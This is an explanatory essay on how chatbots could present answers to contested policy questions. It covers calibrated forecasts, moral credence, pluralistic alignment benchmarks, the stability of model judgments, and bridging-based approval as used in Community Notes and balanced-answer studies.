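Calibration applies to a forecast such as "emissions will be at least 5% lower three years after the tax starts". Suppose a chatbot gives this a 70% chance. A common penalty is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the forecast comes true and 0 if it doesn't. The chatbot's penalty is 0.09 (0.3²) if emissions fall that far and 0.49 (0.7²) if they don't.

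Over many forecasts, this penalty favours chatbots that report their actual estimates. If the real chance is 70%, a chatbot that states 70% receives an average penalty of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). One that exaggerates to 90% averages 0.25 (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81), which is no better than always answering 50%.

Forecasts about a tax are harder to score than forecasts about the weather. If the country never adopts the tax, nobody can score them. If it does, emissions may fall for another reason, such as a recession, so "emissions will fall" is easier to check than "the tax will reduce emissions". A chatbot's maker could build a record of the model's accuracy using taxes that other countries introduce, provided the model makes its forecasts before the results are known.

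Now suppose the chatbot is 70% confident that adopting the tax is right. A supporter of the tax would count the outcome as 1 and give the chatbot a penalty of 0.09, while an opponent would count it as 0 and give a penalty of 0.49. Waiting ten years might not settle which penalty is correct, because the two could agree on every measured effect and still disagree about whether the tax was right.

### What the 70% could still mean

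The number could still have a meaning, but the display would have to state which one.

| Meaning | Possible label | What someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in a moral claim | "This model gives a 70% probability that the tax is right" | Whether the model's probabilities are consistent with one another |
| Share of people | "70% of adults support the tax" | A survey |
| Share of repeated answers | "This model favoured the tax in 7 of 10 answers" | More answers from the same model |
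| The user's considered view | "You would probably support the tax after thinking it over (70%)" | What the user thinks after deliberating |

*Credence* is philosophers' term for a degree of belief. People do seem to have credences about morality and to act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of people whose diet may depend on how they deal with uncertainty about the moral status of animals. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend weighing how good an option is according to each moral theory by one's credence in that theory:

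expected choiceworthiness = Σ (credence in a theory × value of the option under that theory)

Suppose a voter has 70% credence in a theory on which a carbon tax is slightly better than no tax (+1), and 30% in a theory on which it is much worse (−4). The weighted total is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5, so this voter should oppose the tax despite being 70% confident that it is right. A label that shows only the 70% leaves out how much is at stake under each theory.

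The calculation assumes that +1 and −4 are on the same scale, but the two theories may have no common unit. Sepielli (2018), in *Decision making under moral uncertainty*, treats this as one of three serious worries about the approach. The others are whether it makes sense to give moral claims probabilities between 0 and 1, and what someone should do when they are also unsure how to act under moral uncertainty.

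Philosophers also disagree about whether moral claims can be true. Moral realists think some are true whatever anyone believes, so a credence in "the tax is right" resembles a credence in an undiscovered fact. Error theorists think such claims are meant to state facts but are never true, so a 70% credence would be far too high. Non-cognitivists think they express attitudes such as approval, and it is less clear what a 70% credence in an attitude would mean. But MacAskill and colleagues write in *Metaethical Implications*, a chapter of their book, that today's leading non-cognitivists also want to allow for degrees of certainty that an action is right. Moral credences may therefore make sense even if realism is false. Whether or not realism is true, there would be no observable outcome to score them against.

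A voter also has little reason to adopt a chatbot's credence. The voter's own 70% comes from principles they have thought about, while the chatbot's may come from its training text or the preferences of the people who rated its answers.

The share of people who support the tax is much easier to check. A survey has a date, a sample and a margin of error, and voters can use it to see whether their view is unusual. But popularity doesn't make a policy right, and the figure depends on who is surveyed. Experts' opinions are more useful on effects than on values. Nearly all the economists in Koehler's experiment favoured a carbon tax over fuel-economy rules on cost, but their agreement doesn't settle how much a country should sacrifice for future generations.

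A model's estimate of public opinion is no substitute for a survey. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an invented example of two equal-sized groups, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose an option. A model that swapped the two percentages would still get the overall figure of 50% right. In the same way, a model's estimate of national support for a carbon tax could look accurate even if its estimates for rural and urban voters were badly wrong.

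Asking a model the same question several times and counting its answers requires no survey and shows whether one answer was a fluke. But the count describes the model, and getting the same answer 10 times out of 10 may show only that training gave the model a strong leaning. Makers should also say which method they used, because Wu and Bodhwani warn that counts of sampled answers, word probabilities and a model's own stated percentages are not interchangeable.

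Predicting what the user would think on reflection has the advantage of leaving the decision to the user's own values. A researcher could in principle test the prediction by recording it, letting the user read arguments and talk to other people, and then asking for the user's view. But the answer might depend on which arguments came first, and a chatbot that supplied the arguments could make its own prediction come true. The chatbot would also need a lot of information about the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer viewpoints once they had information about the user's beliefs. A chatbot predicting a voter's considered view might therefore leave out the arguments most likely to change it.

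The survey result is the safest of the four to display, as long as it is labeled as a measure of support. A credence is the riskiest because it looks most like a calibrated forecast.

### Covering views, adopting one or mirroring the public

A chatbot can also respond to disagreement about values without attaching a number to its answer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways to do this, which they call kinds of pluralism:

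| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | Answer to the carbon-tax question |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Covers all reasonable answers | Sets out the main positions for and against |
| Steerable | Faithfully adopts a chosen view | Answers for someone who puts low-income households first |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Favours the tax in 60% of its answers if 60% of the public does |

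Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. It suits a voter who is still undecided. Steerable pluralism suits a voter who knows their priorities and wants to see what follows from them, but the answer may rely on a stereotype of the group or outlook it is supposed to represent.

Distributional pluralism would be odd in an ordinary chatbot. If 60% of the public favoured the tax, 60 of every 100 users would get an answer in favour and 40 an answer against, and none would see that others got a different one. This would spread out a model's influence on the electorate, which is one of the hopes for multi-model displays, but it wouldn't help an individual voter decide. Distributional pluralism is more useful for simulating surveys, one of the uses Sorensen and colleagues suggest.

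Overton pluralism depends on which answers count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. The second test works for values, but it could admit a popular falsehood about a carbon tax's effects. They acknowledge the risk of false balance and suggest showing how much support or certainty each answer has. It would be simpler to use the evidence test for claims about emissions and jobs, and the public support test for views about priorities and principles.

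### Measuring how many views an answer covers

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured coverage by asking people whether they felt represented. They recruited 1,208 Americans to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person wrote a short opinion on three of 60 questions and voted on other participants' opinions. The researchers then used an algorithm to group people who had voted alike, and treated each group as one viewpoint.

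Participants also read answers from eight models and rated how well each represented their own perspective, from 1 to 5. A viewpoint counted as covered if the people in its group gave the answer an average rating of at least 4. The measure, called OvertonScore, is the average over all questions of:

coverage = viewpoints covered ÷ viewpoints found

After adjustment for differences between questions, the models scored between 0.35 and 0.42, so a typical answer left out more than half of the viewpoints. The score rose to 0.69 when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it. This is a good argument for showing users several models' answers to questions of values, although a user would have to read all eight to get the full benefit.

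One of the questions was about climate policy and carbon emissions, and the algorithm found four viewpoints on it. None of the models covered more than one:

| Models | Viewpoints covered | Share of participants who held them |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1 of 4 | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick | 1 of 4 each | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4.1 | None | 0% |

The answer from o4-mini represented the majority, who wanted regulation, while Llama 4 Maverick's represented a small group who wanted to balance regulation against the economy. The two answers get the same basic score. A version that weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it gives o4-mini's answer 0.80 and Llama 4 Maverick's 0.05. Showing both answers side by side would have covered two viewpoints and about 85% of participants.

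These figures are rough because each question had only about 60 participants. A viewpoint with 5% support came from about three people, so one person's rating could decide whether it counted as covered. The models are also from 2024 and 2025. Poole-Dayan and colleagues later used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how people would rate newer models on the 15 political questions. The predicted scores were 0.35 for Grok 4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, so newer models did not clearly cover more.

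A model can raise its coverage simply by listing more views, including some that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with a second measure:

validity = viewpoints in the answer that people hold ÷ all viewpoints in the answer

Suppose people hold four views on the carbon tax, and an answer lists three of them plus five that no one holds. Its coverage is 75% (three of four), but its validity is only 37.5% (three of eight). A voter reading it would think opinion was more fragmented than it is, and might spend time on the five extra views. This risk is realistic because *PERSPECTRA*, a benchmark of arguments on 100 controversial topics, found that models overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a set of arguments contains.

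Training can make the problem worse if it rewards only coverage. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models with rewards for matching reference views, avoiding repetition and following a set format. One with 3 billion parameters beat the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS on their main test, but none of the rewards penalised a distinct view that matched no reference. A machine generated the reference views and people reviewed them afterwards, so a high score is weaker evidence that real groups would feel represented.

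### What stable judgments show

A chatbot that favours a carbon tax one day and opposes it the next gives a voter little guidance. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tested for this instability in the weeks before the midterms. Twice a day for 30 days, five chatbot set-ups from Anthropic, Google and Mistral scored 40 actions by US presidents since Barack Obama on a scale from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the US population. They also scored 15 hypothetical reforms.

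The scores were stable. When two set-ups scored the same action on the same day, their scores had opposite signs only 4.3% of the time. By average score, all five set-ups ranked the presidencies in the same order: Obama, Joe Biden, Donald Trump's first term and Trump's second term. But scores for Trump's reshaping of the federal courts ranged from −5 to +5.

Vasilyev changed the order of the items each day but never the wording of the instructions, so the results don't show whether the judgments would stay the same if the question were rephrased. The study cites Moore and colleagues (2024), who found that models' answers were fairly consistent across paraphrases, though less so on controversial topics. It also cites Röttger and colleagues (2024), who found that models' positions changed when they could answer freely instead of choosing from a list.

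A model that gives the same judgment however a question is worded may still be wrong. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's instability from the position it takes and from the range of views it covers. A chatbot could answer every paraphrase of the carbon-tax question with the same one-sided paragraph, which would make it very stable even though it covered a very narrow range of views. Similarly, the agreement on presidents could reflect sound judgment or a shared political lean, and Vasilyev had no correct answers to check it against.

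The instructions also settled most of the value questions in advance. The chatbots had to count only effects on the United States over 50 years and, for the reforms, value each premature death averted at about $10 million. For a carbon tax, the limits on place and time would leave out people in other countries and everyone's welfare after 2076. A chatbot could give the tax a stable low score under these instructions and an equally stable high score under instructions to count the whole world. A stable score shows that the model applies a set of values consistently, but it doesn't show that a voter should accept those values.

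A model's stable answers can also change. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the older Opus 5 scored 8% or 14% of actions as zero (neutral), depending on its settings, compared with at most 2.5% on other days. Nothing on the screen showed the change. A display that reports "7 of 10 answers" should therefore include the date of those answers.

Vasilyev asked the chatbots to rate their own confidence about the reforms and, separately, how much informed experts disagreed. A display could also show the two separately, but a chatbot's rating of expert disagreement is no substitute for asking experts. On six days when Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later knowledge cutoff than usual, it rated the reforms as less contested, averaging 3.49 out of 5 instead of 3.78, although expert opinion had probably not changed on just those days.

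### A display with separate labels

A display for the carbon-tax question could attach a different label to each part of the answer. All the figures here are invented:

| Label | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| Forecast | "If the tax starts in 2028, there is a 70% chance that emissions in 2031 will be at least 5% below 2027 levels. Past forecasts at 70% came true 68% of the time." |
| Models disagree | "An average household would pay $200 to $350 more a year before any rebate. The models disagree about how much of the tax companies would pass on." |
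| Your priorities | "Equal rebates would help low-income households most. Using the money to cut income tax would help higher earners more. Which do you prefer?" |
| Moral disagreement | "People disagree about how much weight to give people born after 2050. More weight strengthens the case for the tax." |
| Public opinion | "In a June survey, 54% of adults supported the tax." |

The display gives a probability only for the forecast and shows the chatbot's past record beside it. It gives no overall verdict, so it doesn't need to show how often the model favoured the tax. Its makers could test whether both supporters and opponents of the tax find the wording fair.

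The text is about 110 words long, compared with four words for "Probably yes (70% confident)". Describing every viewpoint on what people owe to future generations would make it longer. Some users would stop reading after the forecast and take the 70% as a verdict on the tax. Others might confuse the 70% with the survey's 54%, as some participants in Westwood and colleagues' experiments confused a candidate's chance of winning with a share of the vote. Writing "7 in 10" for the forecast and keeping the percentage for the survey might help, but an experiment would have to confirm that.

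Hiding some rows behind a button would save space, but many people would never open them. It would probably be better to show the forecast and the question about priorities first, then expand the parts relevant to the user's answer. A voter who cares mainly about household bills would see the cost estimate and the rebate next. The survey could go last or be left out, since it helps least in deciding whether the tax is a good idea.

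Someone also has to decide which label each claim gets, and campaigns would have a reason to dispute those decisions. A group with a weak forecast about jobs could avoid having it scored by calling it a matter of values, while a group with a strong moral view could present that view as what the evidence shows. One test is whether two people with identical priorities and principles could still disagree about the claim. If they could, at least part of it is about effects, and the display should give the evidence for that part.

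## Showing what opposing sides both accept

The makers of a carbon-tax display could let supporters and opponents of the tax judge whether the display's wording is fair. X already does something similar for corrections. Its users write Community Notes about posts they think are misleading, and according to X, a note appears publicly "if enough contributors from different points of view" rate it as helpful. This method, called *bridging*, selects content approved by people who usually disagree.

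### How the algorithm chooses a note

Contributors propose notes and rate one another's as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain how these ratings decide which notes appear. (Birdwatch was the feature's original name, when X was still Twitter.) The algorithm predicts every rating from four terms:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

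Here *μ* is how favourable ratings are in general, and *i*ᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is *f*ᵤ and the note's is *f*ₙ. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ. *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness after accounting for viewpoint and leniency. The algorithm searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings. In the 2022 version, a note appeared if its *i*ₙ was at least 0.40.

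The algorithm infers users' viewpoints from who has agreed with whom on past notes, without being told who is on the left or the right. In English-language data, the inferred viewpoints closely match the political spectrum.

Suppose 80 left-leaning raters (*f*ᵤ = −1) and 20 right-leaning raters (*f*ᵤ = +1) judge two notes, and *μ* + *i*ᵤ is 0.30 for all of them:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
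| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful (of 80) | 80 | 60 |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful (of 20) | 0 | 15 |
| Total supporters | 80 | 75 |
| Note's viewpoint, *f*ₙ | −0.50 | 0 |
| Note's own term, *i*ₙ | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Does it appear? | No | Yes |

For note A, the formula gives 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 1 for left-leaning raters and 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.50 = 0 for right-leaning ones, which matches their ratings exactly. Note B gets 0.75 from both sides. A simple vote would favour note A, but note B wins because its support doesn't depend on viewpoint.

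If only the 80 left-leaning raters had rated note A, their ratings couldn't show whether the note was helpful or merely partisan. The algorithm handles this by penalising large values, with a penalty five times as high on *i*ₙ as on *f*ₙ. It has to account for 0.70 of each rating (1 − 0.30), and the total penalty is smallest when it attributes about 0.58 to viewpoint (*f*ₙ) and 0.12 to the note itself (*i*ₙ). The note then stays hidden unless people on the other side also approve.

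Wojcik and colleagues ran the calculation twice. Between runs, they removed raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many unhelpful notes. This removed about half of the raters. The filters may keep out careless people, but they also reward contributors for predicting the outcome.

In *What do I think about Community Notes?* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tested a simplified version of the algorithm on simulated notes. Good notes scored 0.30 and more polarising notes with the same average rating scored 0.22, so bridging reduced the advantage of one-sided support but did not remove it.

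X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check its decisions. When a critical note disappeared from a Chinese official's post, some people might have suspected Elon Musk, who has business interests in China, of removing it. Buterin found that 40 of the first 50 ratings were "helpful" but that later raters liked the note less, which was enough to explain its removal. But the explanation was hard to find because the real system adds many rules to the formula. For example, the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.50 if many raters reject a note for the same reason.

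### What changed after bridging

In April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 15,935 Twitter users. People who saw notes that the algorithm had scored highly were about 26% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw the post alone. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. In a separate test on Twitter, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the post. The researchers were evaluating a product of their employer, Twitter.

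Approval of the notes was less even. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the algorithm's choices helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. A note can therefore pass a bridging test among contributors and still appeal more to one side of the public.

Before 28 February 2022, a note needed "helpful" ratings from at least 84% of its raters, whatever their views. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after bridging replaced that rule. A score for how cleanly contributors split into two opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65. But the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%, so contributors criticized one another more even though they divided less along partisan lines.

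Ten independent evaluators also judged 160 of the notes. Notes from after the change scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). The pool of contributors was also growing, which could by itself have made ratings less partisan. But polarisation also fell among people who had contributed in both periods.

### Accurate notes that never appear

Only about one note in ten appears publicly. Many of the rest are probably poor, so this figure doesn't show how often bridging hides a good note. *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) cites more direct evidence from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes debunking election misinformation didn't get enough agreement to appear.

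Notes that do appear often come late. Bertani and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours after the original post, but half of a post's reposts come within about six hours. Opponents may also be able to block a note deliberately. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes.

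X shows Community Notes that call a post misleading but not notes that confirm it. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren looked at posts that users had asked Grok to verify in early 2026. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% true. Contributors had written 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, and X's rules kept all of them hidden. Someone who doubts a true post therefore gets no help from Community Notes, even if contributors on both sides agree that it is true.

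### A second line of disagreement

The algorithm gives each rater a single viewpoint value, but people can share a party and still disagree about whether to trust a health agency. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) tested whether one value was enough by refitting the basic model with two values for each rater and note, using 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes.

To check that the second value wasn't just fitting noise, the researchers predicted ratings left out of the calculation. Adding the second value reduced the prediction error by 6.0%, while adding a third reduced it by only another 0.3%. Raters' positions also carried over between topics. Values estimated without any notes on COVID or Ukraine helped predict how the same people would rate notes on those subjects.

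Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first axis as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions. The second label is less certain. They chose it mainly because notes on COVID and Ukraine lay furthest out on that axis, and the test across topics did not establish that the axis was the same.

Disagreement on the second axis strongly predicts that a note will stay hidden. Among notes that barely divided left from right and had at least 100 ratings, X displayed 71.5% of those nearest the middle of the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it. For example, a note that cites a health agency might appeal to Democrats and Republicans who trust the agency but not to those in either party who don't.

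Adding the second axis to X's model would not be enough to get these notes shown, because the term for each note, *i*ₙ, stayed low in the two-axis version too. Some of the notes may also be less helpful. X would have to decide whether a note should bridge both divides, which would be stricter than the current rule, or only one, which would be looser. An AI display that aims for balance between Democrats and Republicans faces the same choice. Naming an official source may reassure people in both parties who trust officials but put off those who don't.

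### Notes written by AI

The share of notes rated helpful had been falling since May 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). In September 2025, X began letting outside developers run AI programs that propose notes. Human contributors still rate these notes and see a label marking them as AI-written.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built one of these programs and ran it for three months. It wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The AI notes received a higher share of "helpful" ratings than the human notes from left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters alike. Raters' comments suggest they found the AI notes more neutral in tone and better sourced.

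In a model that adjusted for differences between raters and between notes, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes (on a 0 to 1 scale) among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. Another version of the model treats viewpoint as a continuous scale, and its coefficients imply that AI notes lose their advantage at about +0.55 on the right and −1.0 on the left. Strongly right-leaning raters may therefore prefer human notes, but the model fits a smooth curve, which makes its estimates less reliable at the extremes.

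The AI notes got better ratings, but only 13.1% of them appeared publicly, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. The AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and got fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker used only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness (0.21 against 0.18), but the share that would have appeared did not differ significantly.

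*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X's own AI program, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026. For 42% of the posts with a displayed note, no human had proposed one. By September, the number of new notes displayed per day was 86% higher than before AI writers joined.

The Community Writer runs on versions of Grok, one of them trained on what contributors had found helpful. After as few as three ratings, the program can delete a note that seems unlikely to succeed. This saves contributors' time, but it selects notes for approval, so accuracy counts only as far as raters notice and reward it. When Grok cites a Community Note in a fact-check, readers could also mistake this for independent confirmation, even though another version of Grok may have written the note. Human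 raters will at least have approved it.

### Answers that both sides approve of

Bridging can also apply to a chatbot's answers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a politically neutral answer as one that reaches *maximum equal approval*. An answer is a candidate only if no other answer would get higher average approval from one side of an issue without getting lower average approval from the other. The neutral answer is the candidate with the smallest gap between the two sides' average approval.

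Suppose three answers about the invented housing measure get these scores:

| | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Answer B | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Answer C | 0.80 | 0.45 |

Answer A has no gap, but the rule eliminates it because both sides prefer B. B then wins because its gap is smaller than C's. The rule therefore doesn't reward an answer for being equally disappointing to everyone, as a refusal might be. It also gives both sides equal weight, even if one is much larger.

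To test the definition, Stray and colleagues chose 20 American policy disputes, such as abortion, gun control and deportation. For each, they took ten questions or comments from Reddit, ranging from neutral to strongly partisan. Five models answered each prompt in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs. This produced 1,600 answers. Each of the 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

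| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side | Issues on which it came closest to maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| GPT, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
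| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |

The balanced answers were the most successful by a wide margin, and the two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5% on average. Participants' approval of balanced answers was less than 10% below their approval of answers that took their own side. Grok's usual answers were the only ones without a clear liberal lean, but both sides liked them less than the balanced answers, so Grok was not neutral by this definition.

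Balanced answers did worse on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% when they saw a balanced answer on abortion instead of one from their own side, and liberals' approval fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services. Some people objected to hearing the other side at all, including one who wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

The small average penalty for balanced answers is encouraging for companies that worry about losing partisan users. But participants never saw a balanced answer beside one that agreed with them, so the experiment can't show which they would choose. A voter might also approve of two fair-sounding paragraphs and still rely on a wrong figure that appears in both.

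### Showing agreement beside disagreement

Polis, an online discussion tool, can show readers both what opposing sides accept and where they still differ, while a single approved text shows only what they accept. Participants write short statements about an issue and vote on one another's. The software groups people who vote alike and draws a map that places each person near others who voted similarly. It then lists the statements that divide the groups and those that all the groups tend to support.

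Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe a way to score agreement across groups. In simplified form, it multiplies together the share of each group that agrees:

agreement across groups = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2 × …

Suppose one group has 80 people and the other has 20. If 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one agree with a statement, it has 76 supporters and scores 0.18 (0.9 × 0.2). A statement that 60% of each group supports has 60 supporters and scores 0.36. As with the two notes, the less popular text ranks higher because its support comes from both sides. Polis sorts people into groups, while Community Notes places them along a continuous line. Wojcik and colleagues consider the line an advantage because it needs fewer assumptions about where one group ends.

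The Habermas Machine uses AI to write a statement that a divided group could accept. Researchers at Google DeepMind presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in several steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several possible group statements.
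3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner.
4. The members criticise the winning draft, and the system writes new versions that take the criticism into account.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The system closely resembles a synthesiser model, but it works from people's opinions instead of other models' answers. This difference matters for questions about values, because agreement among three models doesn't show that any two voters agree. The machine also doesn't check facts, so its statements can eloquently repeat a mistake that the group shares.

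Miller and colleagues later applied the same idea to Community Notes with Supernotes, a system that combines the notes people have proposed for a post into one that should win broader support. Its developers included Michiel Bakker, who helped create the Habermas Machine, and Jay Baxter of X. The team tested it with recruited participants, not on X. As with the Habermas Machine, a combined text may win support by leaving out whatever one side disliked, so a display should keep the original notes available.

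Choosing statements for their broad support can also lead to vague ones. Nearly everyone could accept "The county should provide decent housing at a fair price", but a voter would learn nothing about the measure from it. Designers should therefore favor statements that could turn out to be wrong, such as "The measure lets the county borrow up to $500 million."

### When shared approval is a poor guide

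People on both sides can approve of something false. Stray and colleagues acknowledge this, and they limited their test to disputes about values. They expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push approved answers towards accuracy, but they have not tested this. In *The Making of Community Notes* (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues), an interview with the designers of Community Notes, Baxter similarly argues that people who usually disagree tend to accept a note only when it is very accurate.

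There is some evidence for this. Miller and colleagues cite an examination of notes about COVID vaccines in which 97% were entirely accurate. But bridging works much better against partisan errors than shared ones, because it depends on at least one side having a reason to look for the mistake. American partisans had little reason to doubt the false story that Chinese cargo planes were helping Iran, and both sides might accept a county's cost estimate that turns out to be wrong.

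The other objection is that bridging can hide a correct claim that one side rejects. Keith Coleman, who leads Community Notes, replies that a note one side rejects may not inform the people who need it and could make them trust the whole system less. Buterin would rather leave ten misleading posts uncorrected than attach one unfair note, because he thinks professional fact-checkers lost the public's trust by seeming to take sides.

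Coleman's reply probably underestimates how much people can learn from a source they dislike, as the experiment with left- and right-leaning fact-checking chatbots suggested. Leaving out a correction can also mislead. Wack and Warren point out that in an earlier experiment, labelling some false headlines made people more likely to believe the unlabelled ones. Readers used to seeing notes may take a missing one as a sign that a post is true.

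The case for staying silent is even weaker for a chatbot, because a voter who asks what a measure would cost needs an answer even if one campaign disputes it, whereas someone scrolling through X didn't ask for a note. If the chatbot included only facts that both campaigns accepted, either campaign could remove a damaging fact by rejecting it. But giving both campaigns' figures equal space could create false balance.

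A display could use approval to choose its wording and its account of each side's values, while choosing its facts by the evidence. For the invented housing measure, it might show:

| Label | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| Both campaigns accept | "The measure lets the county borrow up to $500 million for housing and repay it through the property tax." |
| Supported by evidence, disputed by one campaign | "The county estimates a cost of $60 a year for a typical homeowner. Opponents say $140, because they expect higher interest rates." |
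| The campaigns disagree about what is fair | "Supporters think homeowners should help pay for affordable housing. Opponents think the cost should fall on developers." |

Bridging would leave a gap in the middle row. The display's makers could justify that row's label only if they had checked the county's interest-rate assumption, and they should show that assumption to the reader. Voters on both sides could still judge whether the row describes the dispute fairly without agreeing on which figure is right.
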